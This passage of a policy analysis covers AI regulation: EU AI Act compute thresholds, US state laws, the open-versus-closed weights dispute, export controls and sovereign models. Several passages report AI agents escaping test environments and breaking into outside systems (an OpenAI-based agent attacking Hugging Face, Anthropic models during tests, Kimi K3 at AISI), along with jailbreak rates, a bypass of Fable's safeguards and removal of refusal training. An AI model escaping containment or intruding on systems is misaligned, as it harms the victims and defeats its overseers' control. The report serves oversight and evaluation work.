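The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers, which include chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties also apply to openly licensed models that pose systemic risk, and their developers lose the exemptions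 from the ordinary paperwork.

A developer must estimate the compute before pretraining starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite the compute, but it must provide evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if it considers the model just as capable or influential.

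V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP leaves DeepSeek about 3 per cent below the threshold. The gap is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about what TNO used to train GPT-NL. Several things could close it:

- **Attention.** The estimate leaves out this step, which probably added about 7 per cent for Apertus. DeepSeek compresses it, but half as much would be enough.
- **Post-training.** The Commission counts fine-tuning, and also the computation for writing training examples that the developer keeps private. If the merged V4-Pro wrote about 760 billion tokens and trained on them once, this alone would take it over the line. DeepSeek has not published the number.
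- **Later versions.** The Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model, so any training for the August 2026 version adds to the total.

When counting training compute, developers may leave out the training of teacher models used in distillation. DeepSeek can therefore probably exclude the compute used to train the specialists it merged into V4-Pro, including their reinforcement learning. A company that applied the same reinforcement learning directly to a single model would have to include it. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of compute, large developers could stay below the threshold by training specialists separately and distilling them into one model.

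The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. For V4-Pro that allows anything from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 12.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so DeepSeek could in good faith report a figure below the threshold even if the true one was above it. A developer may also calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The result then depends on the assumed utilisation, and assuming 36 per cent instead of 34 would put V4-Pro above the threshold.

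If V4-Pro is below the threshold, DeepSeek needs a copyright policy and a data summary. If it is above, DeepSeek has all the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including testing V4-Pro for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

### Building on another developer's model

A government that adapts a downloaded model usually takes on none of these duties. The European Commission normally holds someone who modifies a model responsible for the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that compute, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

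Most projects are far below this limit. GoTo, for example, further trained its Indonesian model for eight days on 64 chips, or 12,288 GPU-hours. If the chips were Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, the training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the smallest limit, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A national project that tuned V4-Pro would become responsible for it only if it used more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of what the Swiss team used for Apertus 70B.

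The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the limit now but expects more to do so later. Those who cross it must document only their own changes and the text they added. A company that builds a model into a product for the EU market becomes responsible for the model itself if the model's developer has clearly ruled out its use in the EU.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish anyone during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its second-quarter 2026 level for a year, 3 per cent of it would be about $1.4 billion. For a small public project the €15 million limit matters more, since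 it exceeds what the Dutch state has put into GPT-NL.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and probably trained with about fifty times the threshold amount of compute.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn.

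According to Mondaq, one group of requests concerned model safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed data summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Other reports use the figure of 30 for all the requests together. The Commission did not name the companies publicly, but Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some were Chinese, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic.

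The safety requests followed several incidents. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, and the Commission was still reviewing the companies' answers in October.

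Most large Western developers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures from July 2025 on transparency, copyright and safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, and can expect more questions.

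The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The package delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in education or migration, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 as planned.

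### American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The strictest duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliated companies' revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

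New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, but gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois has a similar law for large frontier developers, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York does.

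Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put the model above the European threshold but below the Californian one. OpenAI would still have to comply with California's law if it has trained another model above the Californian threshold. Under California's revenue condition, a start-up with billions from investors but little revenue has lighter duties than an established company with the same model.

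### The rules applied to five models

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Duties under the EU's rules for models | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B | 5.4 × 10²³ | Copyright policy and data summary | Do not apply |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Copyright policy and data summary | Do not apply |
| A national model tuned from Gemma, with GoTo's chips and time | About 2 × 10²² for the tuning | None for the government; Google is responsible for Gemma | Do not apply |
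| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ before post-training | Copyright policy and data summary if below 10²⁵; everything if above | Do not apply |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not public, very probably above 10²⁶ | Everything, including the duties for systemic risk | Apply |

The coordinator of the consortium behind Prelude is usually the responsible party, not the site that hosts the files. A ministry that uses any of these models for a high-risk purpose will also have its own duties once the delayed rules take effect.

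The next Apertus could fall into a different category. A model with about 111 billion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The Swiss universities would then have the same extra duties as Anthropic, though they could argue that their model is well behind the most advanced ones.

### Whether training compute measures risk

Compute is one of the few things a regulator can ask about before a model exists. Developers reserve chips months ahead, so they can roughly estimate how much compute they will use without running any tests. Most small developers can tell immediately that the rules do not apply to them. Compute is also somewhat related to ability, as the comparison of DeepSeek's two V4 models suggests.

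The connection between compute and capability is much weaker between developers, because methods improve. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat OpenAI's much older GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with about a fifth of the compute, yet the threshold covers GPT-4 but not V3.2.

Distillation makes the problem worse. Anthropic says Alibaba made 151 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer was a thousand tokens long, generating them all would have taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 per cent of the threshold, even if Claude used a trillion parameters for every token. Alibaba could use those answers to teach its models what Anthropic had used far more computation to teach Claude. The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, which let V4-Flash roughly match Pro on reasoning problems.

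Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold is only a first filter. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy". The Commission can change the threshold, add tests of ability or designate an efficient model individually. Tests alone would not be a good replacement, because developers can run them only once a model exists and might choose the ones that make it look harmless. A simple threshold may be better than a long dispute over each model, even if it sometimes misclassifies one.

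Designating a model takes time and evidence, and by then an open-weight developer may already have published the weights. The power to designate therefore works better for closed models, which the developer can still change or withdraw.

People who disagree about the threshold may also disagree about which risks matter. The Act reserves the extra duties for models that match "the most advanced" ones, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4-Pro is three to six months behind the leading models, so it may not belong in that group. Limiting the duties to the most advanced models makes more sense if the main danger comes from abilities that nobody has dealt with before than if it comes from what criminals can do with a model. A model that was the best in the world six months ago is still useful to criminals, and one without a company's filters may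 be more useful to them than the newest closed model.

### What developers disclose

The Swiss team publishes a data summary in the EU's format and a document on the Code of Practice alongside the weights. Readers can check both against the code that rebuilds the training data. OpenAI told Axios that it also publishes summaries of its training data (*Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026), but nobody outside the company can compare them with the data.

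DeepSeek's model card gives V4's design, size and context length, as the exemption for open models requires. The EU summary is meant partly to let publishers check whether a developer has copied their articles, but the card describes V4's training text too briefly for that.

The best comparison of companies' transparency comes from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its data, its compute or how people use its model. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40, partly because the researchers made several questions stricter and scored some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

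IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their data, the risks of their models or how they reduce those risks. The researchers conclude that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much its managers care about it, because the industry has little incentive to disclose. They finalised the scores before the Commission could fine anyone, so the next edition may show whether the law changes this. The index covers companies only, so Apertus and GPT-NL have no score.

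On paper, the companies that build the most capable models have the heaviest duties. An open national model needs a copyright policy and a data summary, which is little extra work for a team that already publishes its data. GPT-NL is the clearest exception to this pattern, because TNO has to do more paperwork than DeepSeek for a much weaker model. Another possible exception is V4-Pro, which may have the same duties as Prelude.

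In practice, publishing training data makes it easier to accuse a developer of copyright infringement. Anyone can search the Apertus data for a copyrighted article and complain, while a publisher that suspects DeepSeek has almost nothing to search. The writers who sued Anthropic learned about its pirated library through a court case, not from a data summary. The requests to companies without summaries could reduce the advantage of secrecy, but only if the Commission insists on enough detail for publishers to recognise their own websites.

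## What can be done after a model is released

If the European Commission ordered Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable, the company could end all use of the model by switching it off on its own servers and its partners'. DeepSeek could respond to a similar order for V4 by deleting the files from its page, but every existing copy would keep working.

### Controls inside and around a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) distinguishes model-level safeguards from system-level ones. Model-level safeguards are behaviors that post-training builds into the weights, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. System-level safeguards are separate programs that a company runs alongside the model to check requests and answers.

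The developer of a closed model has both. It can also look for suspicious patterns across accounts and ban customers. When someone finds a way past the filters, the developer can fix them for everyone at once. It can also stop the service altogether, as happened worldwide in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable and Mythos.

These controls don't catch everything, as the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 show.

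A downloaded model has only its model-level safeguards, and anyone with the weights can remove them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

| Control | Closed model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Customers cannot change the weights | Users can undo it |
| Filtering and monitoring requests | The developer does it | Only a host can do it, for its own customers |
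| Banning users | The developer or a reseller can | A banned customer can run a private copy |
| Updating the model | Reaches everyone | Old copies stay in use |
| Withdrawing the model | Ends all use | Ends new downloads from the developer |

Developers who publish weights therefore have to act before release. They can, for example, leave material on attacking computers out of the training data. This makes a model harder to misuse than teaching it the skill and then training it to refuse, because the user has to supply the missing knowledge. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, who calls this a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". Deciding what to leave out is also hard, because repairing security flaws takes much of the same knowledge as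 exploiting them.

In November 2026 Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights.

Developers can also test a model and warn possible victims before releasing its weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Z.ai had trained it for this work, and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks is a short time to repair that many. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were released.

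After release, the next place to apply rules is the companies that host the model. A company that runs GLM-5.3 for others sees their requests, so it can filter them and close accounts. Moonshot could require this filtering and enforcement in the contract that large hosts of Kimi K3 must sign. But a customer who wants no filter can look for a less careful host or rent chips and run the model themselves.

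Chip controls make misusing a released model only slightly more expensive. Renting enough chips to run K3 would cost about $48 an hour. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chip controls can slow the training of the next model, but misusing the current one takes far fewer chips.

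### The gap as warning time

If the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model today should be publicly available in about six months. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

One of AISI's own tests, "The Last Ones", can be used to check this. It simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

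*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. A company that had planned on a six-month gap would have expected the same ability to be public in early October, about ten weeks too late.

K3 was still weaker at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. By that measure K3 was about five months behind, within the four-to-seven-month range AISI had measured for other open-weight models. The leading American models had by then reached 28.5 steps. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the strongest models took full control in 20 cases on average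 and K3 in none.

For an attacker, though, the first success may matter more than the average. If a model succeeds one time in ten, ten runs give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, ten runs would cost $460. In a real network the failed attempts might set off alarms, but "The Last Ones" has no defenders and does not penalise noise. Ten attempts are also too few to show precisely when models gained an ability, because a model with a one-in-ten chance would fail all ten about a third of the time. An earlier open-weight model could therefore have had the ability without the testers seeing it.

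The warning is also most useful to organisations that can get the closed model, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected ones. A small town hall learned in April that such attacks were possible, but it had to prepare with ordinary measures that AISI recommends anyway, such as installing updates promptly and strictly controlling who can log in.

The same gap appears in an argument about how fast American companies should develop AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wants the largest possible lead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any regulation of the pace.

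### What official testers found

CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on servers it rents, so its results do not depend on the developer's service. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's estimate was three to six months. DeepSeek chose the tests in its report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that are not public, on which V4-Pro did much worse. For example, V4-Pro scored 44 per cent on rewriting programs in another programming language, against 78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

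To combine many tests into one number, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

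GLM-5.2 was closer. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. K3 did better still in July. However, the two institutes called their results preliminary, and CAISI's overall cybersecurity score for K3 comes from a single test.

The testers also examined what the models refuse to do. In September 2025 CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models, when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round refusals. GLM-5.2 did much better on this kind of test, refusing most of 30 plainly malicious requests with or without a jailbreak. CAISI also tried to take control of GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails and documents, and none of the publicly known attacks worked.

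But GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten practical tasks in building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also never refused attack and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

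A refusal rate measured this way is a best case for open weights, because CAISI left the refusals in place. It shows how the model responds to someone who only types requests. Someone willing to alter the weights can get it to refuse less, and CAISI notes that this is true however robust the published model is.

### The dispute over open weights

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published on 24 July by 25 companies and organisations, asks the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. They argue that open weights let small companies and universities use advanced models without paying frontier prices, and that competition lowers costs for everyone. They also argue that customers keep their data and can't be locked in by a single supplier.

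The signatories make a more ambitious argument about security. They say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Many researchers can look for faults in open weights, whereas a closed model can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing. Relying on a few closed models would also create single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

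The companies that signed the open-weights letter have interests of their own. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model.

In July 2026 an agent that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. The security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first sent the material to closed models, whose filters blocked it because it contained many real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on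 its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

Hugging Face adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises defenders to have a model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. The developer of a closed model could meet part of this need by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos, but the developer would decide who qualifies, and the teams would still have to send their logs outside their own systems.

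OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the attack came out of its own testing as a closed developer, and both camps can cite this. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, but OpenAI could find out which models had done it and stop running them. K3 also broke out of a test environment at AISI, but it did not attack other companies. Anyone who runs a private copy of K3 is solely responsible for containing it.

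Critics of open release reply that a company can hold back a harmless model and publish it later, but can't take back a dangerous one. The danger may also grow after release as people find better ways to use the same weights. Amodei argues that nobody can revoke or update weights once they are released. AISI reaches a similar conclusion about models with strong cyber abilities, although it also lists real benefits, including safety research that is possible only with the weights. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, which had signed Nvidia's letter, said hackers had already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

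Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects to a world dominated by open-weight models. Krywko quotes his warning that it could lead to "full AI communism", which Ball called "a dystopian hellscape". Ball seems to worry more about ownership than about hackers. If everyone can copy the best models for free, companies may be unable to earn back what the models cost, and the state might end up funding and directing the work.

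Ball's employer sells closed models. The evidence on what open-weight developers earn is mixed. Moonshot has had to write a licence that requires large hosts to negotiate with it, yet Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, cite estimates that DeepSeek keeps up to 90 per cent of its token revenue after the cost of running the model. The estimates exclude research and training, the costs Ball's objection would concern.

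Much of the security dispute depends on whether defenders can repair flaws before open models can exploit them. If they can, publishing a model some months behind the leading ones does little harm and gives many defenders a useful tool. If repairs take a year, as they might for a hospital with old equipment, a lag of some months is too short. The answer also depends on the threat, since a software update can fix a security flaw but nothing similar protects people from a biological weapon.

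*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position. It supports openness where the risks are manageable, together with safeguards, rules on how people use models, and investment in society's ability to withstand misuse. This approach relies mostly on measures that still work after a model's weights are released, but someone has to decide for each model which risks are manageable.

### The American purchasing order

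The US government has so far mainly restricted buyers. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. Most accounts say the secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed it on 24 July, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June.

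Contractors must check whether they have supplied DeepSeek products or used them in government work, and report it within three business days if they have, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days after the order was signed to request an exception, that the order does not cover national security systems, and that the secretary will review it every year. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025.

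Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. The service stores data in China, where the authorities can demand it, and collects personal details when people open accounts. Researchers also found serious weaknesses in its iPhone app. None of this applies to an agency that downloads V4 and runs it on a server in the United States. CyberScoop adds that some of the privacy concerns would apply to American models too.

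The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A product that simply runs V4 is probably included. Brand and Lambert find it unclear whether the order covers models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights or trained on its models' answers. Nvidia relied heavily on DeepSeek models to train its Nemotron models, so a broad reading would affect an American supplier. Contractors may find it hard to check whether a model is based on DeepSeek's, because a fine-tuned model can have a different name.

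### China's draft export controls

China's proposed export controls would instead apply to developers before they release a model. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export control list. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

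ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights, source code and unpublished design if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, does not.
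- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or number of requests.

The last condition could cover a popular but weaker model, and the draft does not specify whose ranking counts. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports a further requirement, that the developer trained the model on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. If this requirement applies to every model, the rule is much narrower.

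The controls would be looser for open-weight developers. They would not cover technology that is already public, so K3's weights could still be shared freely. New open-source releases could get automatic licences, which let the developer go ahead after registering the export. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas data centre could also get an automatic licence.

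ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. The parameter limit also encourages them to build models with just under 2 trillion parameters. Brand and Lambert thought people had overreacted to the draft. They also report a view that the draft's main aim is to stop foreign buyers taking over Chinese start-ups, as Meta tried to do with Manus.

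The consultation closed on 15 November, and the rule was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The duty to register exports of the listed technologies already applies. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. But registration would let the Chinese government know about a release in advance, and a ministry that grants licences automatically could later stop doing so. Ding and Anderson link the recent cuts in cyber abilities to the draft rule, although Alibaba may also have kept back its Qwen weights to earn more from its own service.

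### Where national models stand

Anyone can download Apertus and Prelude 9B, so the Swiss universities and OpenEuroLLM have no more control over existing copies than DeepSeek has over V4. Prelude has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The risk is still small because both models are much weaker than V4-Pro and K3. Someone planning a cyberattack can get those just as easily and would have little reason to choose Prelude.

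TNO has more control over GPT-NL because it decides who receives the weights. It can refuse an applicant or sue a customer for passing on the files, but it cannot switch off a copy on the customer's server.

A country that builds on a stronger foreign model takes on more risk. The adapted model keeps most of the original's abilities, and further training can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the team adapting it has to test it again even if the original developer tested it well.

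A state can also host open-weight models itself. According to an opinion article in Daily Sabah (2026), Türkiye has its own family of models, Bilge, but also runs Evren, a platform that opened for general access in September 2026 and offers 11 open-weight models on servers in the country. The operator of such a platform can filter requests, close accounts and replace a faulty model for all its users. The operator cannot control officials who paste documents into a foreign chatbot from a personal account, so the article recommends making the internal tool at least as useful as the outside ones.

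## Dependence on foreign models, and the case for building one's own

A country that buys access to a foreign model depends on the company that runs it and on that company's government. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from foreigners, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was available to the public, while Mythos went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners to use in defending computer systems.

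The directive arrived on Friday 12 June at 5.21 p.m. Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

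Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to them. Its older models remained available.

The letter did not explain the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it look for software flaws. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreigners whom the order barred from using Fable could still get the same code from a Chinese model.

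On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos, including for its foreign partners.

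The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless programming requests. It also made four promises to the US government:

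- early access for officials to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by frontier companies.

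Europeans reacted strongly. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that dependence on American technology was "something that we have always known, but never really felt". The European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, said that "the AI war has already begun", as European Business Magazine's *‘The AI War Has Already Begun’* reports. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), which described the suspension as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

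The practical damage was probably small, because customers had had Fable for only three days and could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, the model they had used the week before. A hospital that had spent a year building its software around one model would have been much worse off. The episode matters mainly because the US government could do this to customers in allied countries in one evening, without notice or explanation.

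### How governments build their models

Many governments had begun looking for alternatives before June. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) keeps an index of "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States and China. The index covers projects that a government backs for strategic reasons, with substantial public money for computing power, models or data.

The index's first edition ran to January 2026. Pablo Chavez, one of its three authors, analyses its model projects in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Forty of the 50 projects disclose how they were built. Seventeen teams trained from scratch, 19 started from existing weights and four did both. The 23 projects that used existing weights named base models 36 times in total, since some used several. Llama accounts for 14 of these mentions, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Alibaba's Qwen for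 five and OpenAI's speech model Whisper for three.

CNAS updated the index in August with projects up to June, in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

| CNAS index | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects of all kinds | 139 | 184 |
| Countries or jurisdictions | 56 | 67 |
| Model projects | 50 | About 63 |
| Trained from scratch | 17, plus 4 that did both | 21 |
| Projects that name a base model | 23 | 25 |
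| Appearances of Llama | 14 | 14 |

Llama is still the most common base model, but the number of projects built on it did not rise in the first half of 2026. The number built on Qwen grew by one a quarter during 2025. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists Qwen-based projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. The UAE used Qwen for K2-Think, a reasoning model it released a few months after announcing a large data-centre project with American companies.

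Training from scratch is becoming more common. CNAS estimates that about 40 per cent of model projects do it, though that figure probably includes projects that also use an existing base. About two thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. South Korea's A.X K1 has 519 billion, of which 33 billion are active. A group led by SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times GPT-NL's total. The run took 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would have cost between $3.6 million and $5.4 million, but SK Telecom had to buy its own.

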